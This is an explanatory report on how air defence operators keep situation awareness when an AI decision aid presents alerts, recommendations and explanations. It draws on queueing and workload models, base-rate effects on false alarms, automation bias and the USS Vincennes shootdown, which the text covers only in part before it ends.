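# Operator situation awareness in long air defence engagements when an AI decision aid shows alerts, recommendations and explanations together

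## The operator's task, situation awareness and the three kinds of message

Air defence protects ships, troops and places on the ground from aircraft, missiles and drones. A crew of operators watches a computer display of everything flying in the area, works out which objects are dangerous and decides whether to fire. Software has helped with parts of this work for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules. An AI decision aid is software that assesses the same objects and advises the operator, who still makes the decision. It can display three kinds of message: alerts that something has happened, recommendations about what to do, and explanations of the reasons. An operator can use all three, but reading them leaves less time to watch the objects themselves, and operators have little time during a raid.

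Research on such displays grew after 1988, when the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they had mistaken for an attacker. The subject is still pressing. In 2026, the US Army's air defenders were facing the largest air and missile defence fight in the country's history, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses*.

### From detection to the decision to fire

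Air defence crews work with tracks, the records a combat system keeps of each detected aircraft, missile or drone. *Real-Time Three-Dimensional Graphics Display for Antiair Warfare Command and Control* (Dennehy, Nesbitt and Sumey, 1994) describes how US Navy ships build a track. Radar and other sensors detect the object repeatedly, and the combat system links these detections into a single record with a position, altitude, speed and heading. Ships exchange tracks to share one picture, which often reaches beyond 300 nautical miles and may hold more than 100 aircraft.

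Each track appears on the display as a symbol. To read its details, the operator "hooks" it by selecting it with a trackball and pressing a button, which opens a panel of text. On the displays that Dennehy and his co-authors knew, altitude appeared only in that panel. An operator who wanted to know whether an aircraft was descending had to hook it and watch whether the number fell.

The crew then tries to identify the track. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio challenge. According to *Division Officer Training*, the US Navy's course notes for junior officers, an aircraft that does not answer may be neutral, hostile, or friendly with a broken transponder. Crews therefore look at other evidence as well. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) lists 18 cues that US Navy air defence personnel use. The six most important are where the aircraft came from,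 its transponder reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a commercial air lane and its radar emissions. Experienced personnel start by guessing the type of aircraft, then check whether the cues fit. When a cue does not fit, they tend to keep the guess and sometimes find a reason for the mismatch.

Threat evaluation comes next. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, describe it as a continuing judgement of whether an aircraft means to do harm, and a ranking of the aircraft by the danger they pose. The crew has to judge both capability and intent. Capability is fairly easy to estimate and depends on factors such as the aircraft's weapons, the size of its formation and its distance from whatever the crew is defending. Intent is harder, because the crew has to infer it from speed, heading, altitude, radar use and recent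 behaviour.

Weapon assignment means matching weapons to threats within the rules of engagement (the orders on when a crew may fire). A crew or its software can work down the ranked list and give each threat the best weapon still free, or it can look for the best assignment overall. Suppose launcher 1 has a 90 per cent chance of hitting threat A and an 80 per cent chance of hitting threat B, while launcher 2 has an 80 per cent chance against A and 10 per cent against B. Working down the list, the crew gives launcher 1 to A and is left with launcher 2 for B, for an expected 1.0 hits. Swapping the launchers gives 1.6. With many threats and launchers, the exact best assignment becomes very hard to compute, and Roux and van Vuuren note that the problem is NP-complete. This is one reason crews have long had software for weapon assignment, whereas threat evaluation, which involves guessing intent,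 has been harder to automate.

The last step is the decision. The commander can fire, send a fighter to look at the aircraft, warn it by radio or raise the crew's readiness. After an engagement, the crew checks whether the missile hit and starts again if necessary. All of this can happen very fast. Dennehy and his co-authors mention, for example, anti-ship missiles that a ship detects only seconds before impact.

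### Who sits at which console

On a warship the crew works in the combat information centre, a dim room full of screens. Ziezulewicz (2025) reports in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* that 10 to 20 sailors stand watch there. They wear headsets, typically with one voice circuit in each ear. Liebhaber and Feher counted more than 20 consoles in a typical centre, with up to eight different interface formats, and noted that crews still wrote some critical data on a whiteboard or notepad.

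The Patriot, a US ground-based missile system, has a much smaller crew. AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, describes three people in a truck-mounted shelter who judge whether the battery can engage a track. According to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019), the officer authorises fire and an enlisted operator launches the missile. The table lists the main positions, with the ship's tracking team taken from *Division Officer Training*. Position titles vary between services and change with each generation of equipment.

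| Position | Where | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical action officer | Ship | Leads the watch and answers for the use of the ship's weapons when the captain is absent |
| Ship's weapons coordinator | Ship | Coordinates the weapons and receives the tracking supervisor's reports |
| Tracking supervisor | Ship | Oversees the operators who track and identify aircraft |
| Air detector-tracker | Ship | Detects aircraft and keeps their tracks current |
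| Identification operator | Ship | Works out what each track is |
| Electronic warfare operator | Ship | Reports radar signals from other aircraft and ships |
| Air intercept controller | Ship | Directs the fighters assigned to the ship |
| Tactical control officer | Patriot | Assesses tracks and authorises fire |
| Tactical control assistant | Patriot | Assesses tracks with the officer |
| Communications specialist | Patriot | Runs the battery's communications |

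An AI decision aid may therefore have several users with different needs. The identification operator needs to know what a track is, while the tactical action officer, who cannot hook every track personally, needs to know which few deserve attention.

### Raids and lulls

A long engagement here means hours of air defence by the same crew, with raids, surges of messages and quiet spells. US Navy destroyer crews have spent many such hours in the Red Sea, where from October 2023 they shot down drones and missiles launched from Yemen, at times almost daily. One serving officer told Ziezulewicz that crews were under high stress the whole time they were in the area.

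The work in a raid grows with the number of tracks. Crews in the Red Sea would "hook and look", which meant selecting an unknown track, trying to identify it, then checking it again in case the system had confused it with a neighbouring one. A former destroyer captain called this hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and harder still with missiles and drones among them. Drones slow identification because they fly much like aircraft. An aid that attached one alert, one recommendation and one explanation to each of 15 tracks would add 45 messages. A surge occurs when messages arrive faster than the operator can handle them, even for a short time.

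Lulls carry a different risk. Sand and weather in the Red Sea produce false tracks that look like something fast heading for the ship and then vanish. Crews routinely clear these tracks from the display, and the same captain feared that someone doing so for the hundredth time might clear the track of a real missile.

### Situation awareness, with one track as the example

An operator has situation awareness when they perceive what is happening, understand what it means and correctly expect what will happen next. This definition follows Mica Endsley, the engineer whose three-level model most researchers use. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, call the levels perception, comprehension and projection.

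For example, an aircraft has just come within 50 nautical miles of a ship. It is descending and flying at 360 knots, is some way off the nearest air lane, and has not answered the transponder challenge.

- **Perception.** The operator has noticed the track and can give its distance, its height and the fact that it is descending.
- **Comprehension.** The operator sees that these facts fit an airliner with a broken transponder on its way down to land, and fit a military aircraft on an approach to the ship equally well. The identity is open, and the track matters because it is coming closer.
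- **Projection.** At 360 knots the aircraft covers six miles a minute, so on its present course it will be 20 miles away in five minutes. An airliner should turn towards its airport before then. An attacker might switch its radar from searching to following a single target.

An operator can fail at any level, and may know an aircraft's height to the nearest hundred feet but have decided too early that it is an airliner. The levels do not run strictly in order. *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness* (Nofi, 2000) describes them as a continuous process in which people interpret facts as they take them in. An operator who expects an attack will look at the radar emissions before the air lane. Nofi also found that the term "situation awareness" was used loosely, with nearly every writer defining it anew, and some psychologists still doubt that it names any single thing in the mind.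 Even so, display designers can use the concept to replace "does the operator know what is going on?" with questions that have right and wrong answers.

The available information also limits how aware an operator can be. In *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), the proceedings edited by Garland and Endsley, Charles Billings distinguishes ideal awareness, which matches reality perfectly, from attainable awareness, which is what a perfect observer could learn from the available information. If no sensor can tell the airliner from the military aircraft, arranging the messages differently will not help the operator do so. A display can bring the operator's actual awareness closer to the attainable level but not beyond it, and it can make clear that the aircraft's identity is still in doubt.

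### How researchers measure situation awareness

The best-known test is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Endsley describes in the same proceedings. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays, asks the operator factual questions and then resumes the simulation. The experimenter draws the questions at random from a list that covers everything the operator needs to know, because people who can predict the questions will watch for the answers. Endsley advises against freezing the simulation in the first three to five minutes, when the operator is still building a picture of the situation, or twice within a minute. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a set margin of the true value, and a question left blank counts as wrong.

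The questions can test each level separately. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025; Tristan Endsley, not Mica) asked whether a fuel pump in a simulated cockpit was on, whether the level in a tank was rising or falling, and whether the tank would drop below its limit within 30 seconds. For the example track, the equivalent questions would be "Is it descending?", "Could it be an airliner?" and "Will it be inside 20 miles in five minutes?"

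SAGAT needs a simulator because researchers can't pause a real raid. Critics also object that blank screens make it partly a test of memory, because an operator who knows exactly where to find an altitude may not remember it. Questions asked during the task, with the displays still on, avoid both problems. The researcher records the answer and how long it took. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that the question itself can direct the operator to something he or she had missed, such as a descending aircraft.

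Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect. Operators score their own awareness after the session, on a questionnaire such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), so the ratings do not interrupt the task. The method works at sea as well as in a laboratory. However, self-ratings can differ sharply from test scores. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that most studies comparing SART with question-based tests found no significant correlation between them.

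The gap arises partly because an operator who never noticed a track has no reason to give a low rating. People also forget the periods when they were lost, and they rate themselves higher when the session ended well. If the operator decided that the example track was an airliner and it then turned away, the rating afterwards may be high even if, in a freeze two minutes earlier, the operator gave the wrong height for the aircraft and wrongly said it was climbing. Mica Endsley interprets self-ratings as reflecting confidence and workload more than awareness. An aid that gives fluent reasons could plausibly raise confidence without adding knowledge, so self-ratings alone are weak evidence that an aid improves awareness.

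The other common substitute is task performance, measured by how fast the operator responds, how many threats get through and how many friendly aircraft the crew engages. These outcomes matter in their own right, but they measure awareness only indirectly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Experts can perform well out of habit even when their awareness is poor, and beginners can be fully aware of the situation and still choose badly. A decision aid weakens this association further, because an operator who accepts good recommendations will score well while knowing very little about the air situation. Some researchers use expert observers or eye tracking instead, although eye tracking shows where people looked and not what they took in.

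### Alerts, recommendations and explanations

An alert is a message that something has happened or needs attention. For the example track, it might read "descending, now inside 50 miles". The operator could have found this by hooking the track and watching the altitude, but the alert saves that time.

A recommendation proposes an identification, a priority or an action, such as "Warn by radio". "Probable military aircraft" would also be a recommendation, because it proposes an identity that the operator can accept or reject. A recommendation can be wrong even when every alert on the screen is correct.

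An explanation gives the evidence, reasoning or uncertainty behind an assessment or recommendation, such as "no transponder reply, off the air lane, speed fits either type". The first two facts count against the aircraft, while its speed does not help identify it. The inconclusive speed is as important to report as the other two facts, and an operator who reads only "warn by radio" would not learn about any of them.

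The three types of message affect different parts of situation awareness. An alert mainly helps perception, and an explanation can help comprehension if there is time to read it. A recommendation may help neither, because the operator can follow it without knowing the aircraft's altitude. None of the example messages helps much with projection. Smith and colleagues suggest that a display that could detect poor awareness could add alerts when perception is weak, combine information when comprehension is weak, and add predictions when projection is weak.

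Real displays often mix the types, most commonly in a threat ranking. The older rule-based system that Dennehy and his co-authors built ranked all tracks by threat and used the ranking to cue the operator's assessment. Liebhaber and Feher proposed a similar list, with each track's number, bearing, type and threat rating. When a track jumps from ninth place to second, the move is both an alert that something has changed and a recommendation to look at that track next. The list doesn't explain the ratings, so Liebhaber and Feher designed a separate window that opens when the operator hooks a track, with bars showing how far each cue raises or lowers its threat rating.

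Other messages are harder to classify. "Will be inside 20 miles in five minutes" is an alert about something that has not happened yet. A red symbol marks a track for attention and also implies an identity. "Descending" can announce an event or serve as evidence of hostile intent, depending on what appears next to it. These cases matter when comparing studies, because a display that one research team describes as giving alerts may also give advice.

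### Workload, the out-of-the-loop problem and automation bias

Workload is the share of an operator's time and mental capacity that the task takes. Researchers measure it by how much of the time the operator is busy, or by rating scales such as NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on burdens including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Gary Reid explains in the 1995 proceedings that workload can only be inferred, not observed directly, and that the same task may really be harder for a person who is unwell that day. It may also be harder for an operator in the sixth hour of a watch. Workload and situation awareness are separate, although Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness tended to fall as workload rose. Low workload does not guarantee awareness, because an operator with nothing to do may have stopped looking.

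When automation does the assessing or deciding, operators can lose awareness and readiness to step in, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Billings held that people must be informed of a system's operation and involved in it to stay in command. A display full of explanations may inform operators without involving them in the work.

Automation bias is accepting an aid's advice, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence. In the example, the operator might send the radio warning because the aid proposed it, without looking at the air lane. The bias is harder to notice when the aid is silent. If it issues no alert about the descending aircraft, an operator who relies on alerts may never hook the track.

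## What models of attention and workload predict

Nobody can stage a real raid to compare displays, and exercises yield few measurements. *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants* (Iversen and DiVita, 2019) estimates that plotting how a US warship's performance falls as the threat grows would take tens to hundreds of data points, while fleet exercises might supply one or two a year. Models are an easier substitute. Three simple ones apply to a display that mixes alerts, recommendations and explanations: a budget of the operator's time, a calculation of how often alerts are right, and an argument about what operators stop learning when an aid assesses the situation for them.

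### The time budget

The share of time an operator is busy equals the time spent on each message divided by the average interval between messages. If this ratio exceeds 1, work arrives faster than the operator can do it. Maas and Wynia (2000), in *An Advanced Information Management Support System to Improve the Decision Making Process*, similarly define information overload in naval command centres as a need for processing that exceeds processing capacity.

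In 1996, researchers recorded an alert every 11.5 seconds on a console of Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. If an operator is assumed to need 6 seconds to deal with an alert, 4 more for a recommendation and 8 more for an explanation, reading everything takes 18 seconds per alert, which is longer than the interval between alerts. A designer could replace these assumed times with real measurements. In 15 minutes, 78 alerts arrive and the operator handles 50, leaving 28 waiting. Clearing those 28 would take more than eight minutes even if no new alerts came, long enough for an aircraft 50 miles away to reach the ship at 360 knots.

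One remedy is to show an explanation only when the operator asks for it. If the operator opens one in ten, the average handling time falls to 10.8 seconds and the busy share to 0.94, so on average the operator keeps up. Alerts still wait, because they arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. The simplest model of such a queue is M/M/1, with random arrivals, random handling times and one operator. Its mean wait is s²/(a − s), where s is the mean handling time and a is the mean interval between alerts. The mean wait is 36/5.5, or 6.5 seconds, for alerts alone, and 116.6/0.7, or about 167 seconds, when the operator opens one explanation in ten.

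| What the operator reads | Seconds per alert | Busy share | Mean wait | Time left in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | 6 | 0.52 | 6.5 s | 7 min 10 s |
| Alerts and recommendations | 10 | 0.87 | 67 s | 1 min 57 s |
| The same, plus one explanation in ten | 10.8 | 0.94 | 167 s | 55 s |
| Everything | 18 | 1.57 | Grows without limit | None |

Occasional explanations add less than a second per alert on average, but they add 100 seconds to the mean wait. When the aid shows just alerts and recommendations, the operator has only 1.5 seconds to spare per alert, and the explanations take up more than half of that.

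The last column matters most for situation awareness, because it shows the time left over for looking at the tracks themselves. DiVita, Morris and Osga (2005), in *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, included this time in a model of a US Navy air warfare coordinator working from a display that listed tasks as icons. Whenever the list is empty, the modelled operator "takes a vacation" to study the tactical map. If a task arrives meanwhile, the operator finishes looking before starting on it. Each look lasted about 8.5 seconds on average and added about the same amount to the mean wait.

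DiVita and colleagues compared the model with a real operator during the first 33 minutes of a simulated scenario, when 46 tasks arrived at a steady rate of one every 42 seconds. The tasks waited 20.3 seconds on average. The model gave 24.6 seconds when handling times varied as widely as in M/M/1, and 20.4 seconds after the researchers fitted a narrower spread. The second figure is close, but the researchers tested it on only one operator and fitted the spread to the same data they were trying to predict. The comparison therefore supports using a queue to describe an operator's work more than using one to forecast the work on a new display.

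### Where real operators depart from the queue

A raid would break several assumptions of the M/M/1 formula. One is that alerts arrive at random around a constant average rate, whereas a raid bunches them together. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, simulated one remote pilot making radio calls for 4 to 12 air taxis. With the number of aircraft held constant, some of the longest queues formed in the runs with the lowest average busy share, because the calls came in clusters. An average over a whole watch would hide such surges.

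The formula also assumes that handling times vary widely. If reading an alert and its recommendation always took exactly 10 seconds, and opening an explanation always took 8 more, the mean wait would be 87 seconds instead of 167. People also speed up under pressure. Pilots in the experiment behind Saephan and Sadler's simulation took 14.6 seconds per call with 4 aircraft and 13.6 with 12. The same speed-up of 6.5 per cent would cut the wait from 167 seconds to about 73. But the formula leaves out the time spent switching from one alert to the next. One second per switch would raise the handling time to 11.8 seconds, more than the 11.5 available, and the queue would grow without limit.

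A 15-minute surge would also be too short to produce the full wait, because a queue this close to saturation takes hours to settle at its long-run average. An operator who began with nothing waiting would see shorter delays. For these reasons, 167 seconds is a poor forecast for any particular crew. The steepness of the curve is more dependable. Once an operator is busy nine-tenths of the time, a small addition to each message adds a lot of waiting.

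The biggest departure from the model is that real operators don't read everything in order. They deal with urgent alerts first, skim some items and skip others. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models skimming by letting the operator handle each task quickly or thoroughly. Handling is fastest at a moderate level of stress or workload, and slower above or below that level.

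In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) worked out that someone reviewing an AI system's output should check an item only if the chance that it contains an error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the value of a unit of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the penalty for an error that gets through. As the queue grows, each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so θ rises and the reviewer should check less. In their worked example, making risky items more common lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent. A reviewer would therefore check an item with a 25 per cent chance of error when risky items were rarer, but let it through when they were more common.

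Bartolucci and Vivo intended the rule for office work such as code review and did not test it on people. In air defence both the numerator and the denominator are large, since an error may mean shooting down an airliner and a delay may let a missile through. But the reasoning still applies to an operator who stops opening explanations during a surge. An observer would probably call that automation bias, although the operator may be making the best use of the time.

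### Workload beyond busy time

Engineers have long used rough limits on how busy an operator should be. According to research cited by Saephan and Sadler, people controlling several vehicles perform worse when they are busy less than 40 per cent or more than 70 per cent of the time. With alerts alone, the Aegis operator in the example is busy 52 per cent of the time, which is within these limits. Adding a recommendation to every alert raises this to 87 per cent, even if the operator opens no explanations. Saephan and Sadler doubt that one range suits every job, so a figure outside the limits is only a warning sign.

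The share of time an operator is busy also doesn't measure how hard the work is. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski used a model of console workload with two further factors: how often the operator switches between tasks or tracks, and how much thought each track demands. An unknown or suspect track demands more thought than a friendly one. They expected a switch from one kind of task to another, such as classifying to engaging, to add more workload than a move to the next track within the same task. On this model, two displays that keep an operator busy for the same share of the time can impose very different workloads. Ten alerts in a row are similar tasks, but an alert about one aircraft that arrives while the operator is weighing the evidence on another forces a change of both track and task.

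To test the model, de Greef and Arciszewski gave 18 university students a simplified naval console with 9, 19 or 34 tracks. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose clearly from each scenario to the next. The number of tracks behaving in a hostile way also rose, from 1 to 7 to 16, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more tracks from that of harder ones.

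Studies that count objects instead of messages also find a limit to how much operators can handle. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report a simulation in which operators supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were both significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether events came slowly or quickly. The operators were redirecting their own missiles, not identifying unknown tracks, so the figure of 16 may not apply to air defence.

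Overload can also cause more overload. Maas and Wynia adapted a model from research on organisations, then interviewed naval officers and watched command teams in training. In the model, overloaded people narrow their attention and filter out too much, which further reduces what they can process. Cummings and colleagues describe a case of this at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Hundreds of alarms went off within a short time, and the operators coped by concentrating on a few wrong ideas about the fault and ignoring evidence that didn't fit.

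Maas and Wynia found that time was the main bottleneck. Officers spent so long collecting information and discarding what was irrelevant that they had too little time left to assess the rest. A filter would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because relevant information alone can overload an operator. Uncertain information also adds work, because people look for more information to resolve the uncertainty. An explanation such as "speed fits either type" may therefore take more of an operator's time than the 8 seconds needed to read it.

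The same finding also exposes a weakness in the time budget, which counts every message as extra work. An explanation that gathers the transponder reply, the air lane and the altitude in one place could save the operator from hooking the track and looking for them. Bartolucci and Vivo state that an aid saves time only if the time spent checking the AI's output, plus the expected time spent repairing errors that get through, is less than the time the job takes by hand. Suppose that assessing a track unaided takes 25 seconds and reading all three messages takes 18. The aid saves 7 seconds per track before repairs. If one track in ten then needs 70 seconds of repair work, repairs average 7 seconds per track and cancel the saving.

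The occasional repairs of AI errors do further harm because they are unpredictable. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI help cut the average time per task by 15 per cent, but a few tasks came back with errors, and each one held up the whole queue. As a result, tasks waited longer than they did without AI unless the team was already busy at least about three-quarters of the time.

### How often the alerts are right

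Many alerts will be false, although this section has so far treated all alerts the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and an aid flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 hostile tracks and 49.5 harmless ones, so only about 16 per cent of its 59 alerts are correct.

This surprises people because an aid that is right about 95 per cent of tracks sounds reliable. The cause is the low base rate, meaning that only a small share of all tracks are hostile. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming. Lowering the air defence aid's false-alarm rate would help far more than catching every hostile track, which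 would raise the share of alerts that are correct only to 17 per cent.

| Harmless tracks wrongly flagged | False alerts per 1,000 tracks | Alerts that are right, if the aid still catches 95% | Hostile tracks caught, if designers only raise or lower the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 9% | 9.8 of 10 |
| 5% | 49.5 | 16% | 9.5 of 10 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 49% | 8.3 of 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 91% | 5.8 of 10 |

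The third column assumes that engineers improve the aid's sensors or software, so that false alarms fall and it misses no more hostile tracks than before. The last column assumes that they change only how much evidence the aid needs before it issues an alert. The figures use the standard model of signal detection, in which the evidence for hostile and harmless tracks forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If the aid requires enough evidence to reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, it misses four hostile tracks in ten.

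Designers of warning systems have often preferred false alarms to misses, but people who hear too many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 result by Sorkin and Woods that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

The base rate of hostile tracks changes during a long engagement. If 100 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile during a raid, 68 per cent of the example aid's alerts are correct, with no change to the software. The absence of an alert also becomes less reliable evidence that a track is safe, because one unflagged track in 172 is hostile during the raid, compared with about one in 1,900 during the lull. An operator who has spent four quiet hours learning that alerts are usually false and unflagged tracks are usually safe would enter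 the raid with expectations that no longer match the aid's reliability.

False alerts also use up the time budget. Reading all three messages for 59 alerts takes nearly 18 minutes, 15 of them spent on harmless tracks. Explanations could be most useful when false alerts are this common, because the operator needs a quick way to identify the one alert in six that is true, and an alert alone doesn't provide one. An explanation can help if it shows evidence that separates true alerts from false ones, such as whether the aircraft is following an air lane. If the display gave the same reasons for both, it would only add reading time.

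### What operators learn by assessing tracks

The time budget treats a recommendation as cheap: 4 seconds of reading in place of an assessment that might take 20 or more. The argument from engagement treats that saving as the problem. It runs as follows:

1. Operators learn about a track largely by assessing it. They hook it, compare the cues, form a guess and test it.
2. A recommendation gives them the result without the work.
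3. Operators who already have a result do less of the work themselves.
4. They therefore know less about the track and are less ready to step in, which is the out-of-the-loop problem.

The idea that people learn by assessing is an old one in automation research. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are least prepared when they are most needed. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided control work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. An alert takes over part of the monitoring. A recommendation also takes over generating and selecting options, the steps in which the operator would otherwise have had to consider what the track might be.

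An operator who is given a result, such as "probable military aircraft", could still do the work of checking it, as they might check a colleague's opinion. However, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gathers evidence that people overseeing AI agents often don't. Users who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, and software developers lose touch with code they are supposed to review. Some of this evidence is self-reported, and none of it comes from people facing an incoming missile. The paper also describes agents that produce more material than anyone can review, so the same aid can overload people and leave them passive.

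The main objection is that operators can spend the time they save on the wider picture. Someone who accepts a recommendation about one aircraft may know less about that aircraft but have time to hook three others. DiVita and colleagues' model supports this, because the modelled operator returns to the tactical map whenever no task is waiting. If an aid had halved the handling times, the time free for the map would have risen from about 52 to 76 per cent.

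The strength of the objection depends on the operator's workload. During a surge, all the time saved goes to tracks that would otherwise get no attention. In a lull, the operator already has plenty of time for the map, and more spare time may do harm, since de Greef and Arciszewski warn that too little work can be as damaging as too much. A navy might also respond to the time saved by giving each operator more tracks or cutting the crew, which would leave nobody with time for the wider picture.

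Both arguments could be right, but about different tracks. Researchers could test this in a SAGAT freeze by asking separately about tracks that came with a recommendation and tracks that did not. If the engagement argument holds, operators with the aid should score lower than operators without it on the tracks with recommendations. If the objection also holds, they should score higher on the other tracks, and an average over all the questions could show no difference.

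### Explanations between the two models

If operators lose awareness because a recommendation hides the evidence, as the engagement argument holds, an explanation that shows the evidence should restore some of that awareness. But under the time budget, reading explanations for all 78 alerts in a 15-minute surge would take more than ten minutes, leaving operators less time to watch the tracks.

Explanations are most useful in a surge, when operators are most likely to accept a recommendation unchecked, but that is also when operators have the least time to read them. This conflict disappears in a lull, when the operator has time to spare and needs something to think about. Opening one explanation in ten during a surge would take only about a minute in total, but the operator would have to pick the right one and may not be able to tell which recommendation is doubtful without reading the reasons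 for it.

It is also uncertain whether reading counts as engagement. An operator who reads "no transponder reply, off the air lane" learns two facts about the track, but one who looked for those facts might also have noticed that the aircraft had started to turn. If people gain awareness mainly by searching and comparing, a finished explanation takes away more of that work and also uses 8 seconds of their time. None of the models includes an estimate of how much awareness operators gain in those 8 seconds.

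## Investigations of mistaken shootdowns

Investigations of mistaken shootdowns can sometimes show how a real crew lost awareness, while models can only suggest how this might happen. This is because investigators compare recorded data with what the crew remembered seeing and saying. Three American cases have detailed official findings. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, the recorded data showed an airliner climbing while the crew believed a fighter was diving at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted false missile reports from their computer. On the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024, the operators on watch did not know that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had failed.

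### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the cruiser destroyed the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what the consoles could have shown at each moment.

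| Time (UTC) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, civilian transponder code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet and climbing, civilian code only | An F-14 fighter, after one military transponder reply |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet and climbing | Some operators later recalled a descent |
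| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet and climbing | Reports of a descent began soon afterwards on the command voice circuit |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet and climbing, first missile launched | Several operators recalled 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

The crew's first error was misidentifying the aircraft. Its transponder sent only a civilian code, but on a separate panel the identification supervisor saw a military reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had hooked the track as it left the airport and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the panel kept receiving replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to move its range setting by hand. Fogarty's team thought the military reply could have come from an aircraft on the ground there, since radio signals were travelling unusually far in that day's weather.

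The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the voice circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on the ship's large screens. The label served as a recommendation without an explanation. Nobody looking at the screens could tell that it was based on a single reply that the combat system had never linked to that track. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him.

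The error about altitude is harder to explain. When the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. The readout on his own console would have shown it climbing. He told investigators that he repeated his warnings in every gap on the circuit because he feared that the gunboats were distracting his superiors. He may have confused range with altitude, or given only ranges, which listeners mistook for altitudes. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was sure an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the data fit.

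Rogers's main air defence adviser had a readout in front of him but passed the reports on without checking the readout. He later said that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was following the gunboats on a large screen, which could not show altitude in real time, and he usually left the console readouts to operators better trained to read them. Rogers learned of the aircraft about 3 minutes 40 seconds before deciding to fire.

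The volume of messages made it harder for the crew to check information. The Navy had reserved the command voice circuit for a few senior positions, but operators from at least six other positions had joined it. Traffic was so heavy that information was hard to get across, and the crew had to switch between two circuits as the sound degraded. The air defence adviser was also reporting by radio to the admiral's staff. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the floor.

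The crew also had reasons to expect a fighter. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Based on that experience, a challenged aircraft was very likely to be military, even though more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the area.

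Senior officers disagreed about whether the two errors changed the outcome. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they had not, because even without the F-14 label the track would still have been an "assumed hostile" heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. The crew's version also influenced Crowe's first public account, which had the airliner diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

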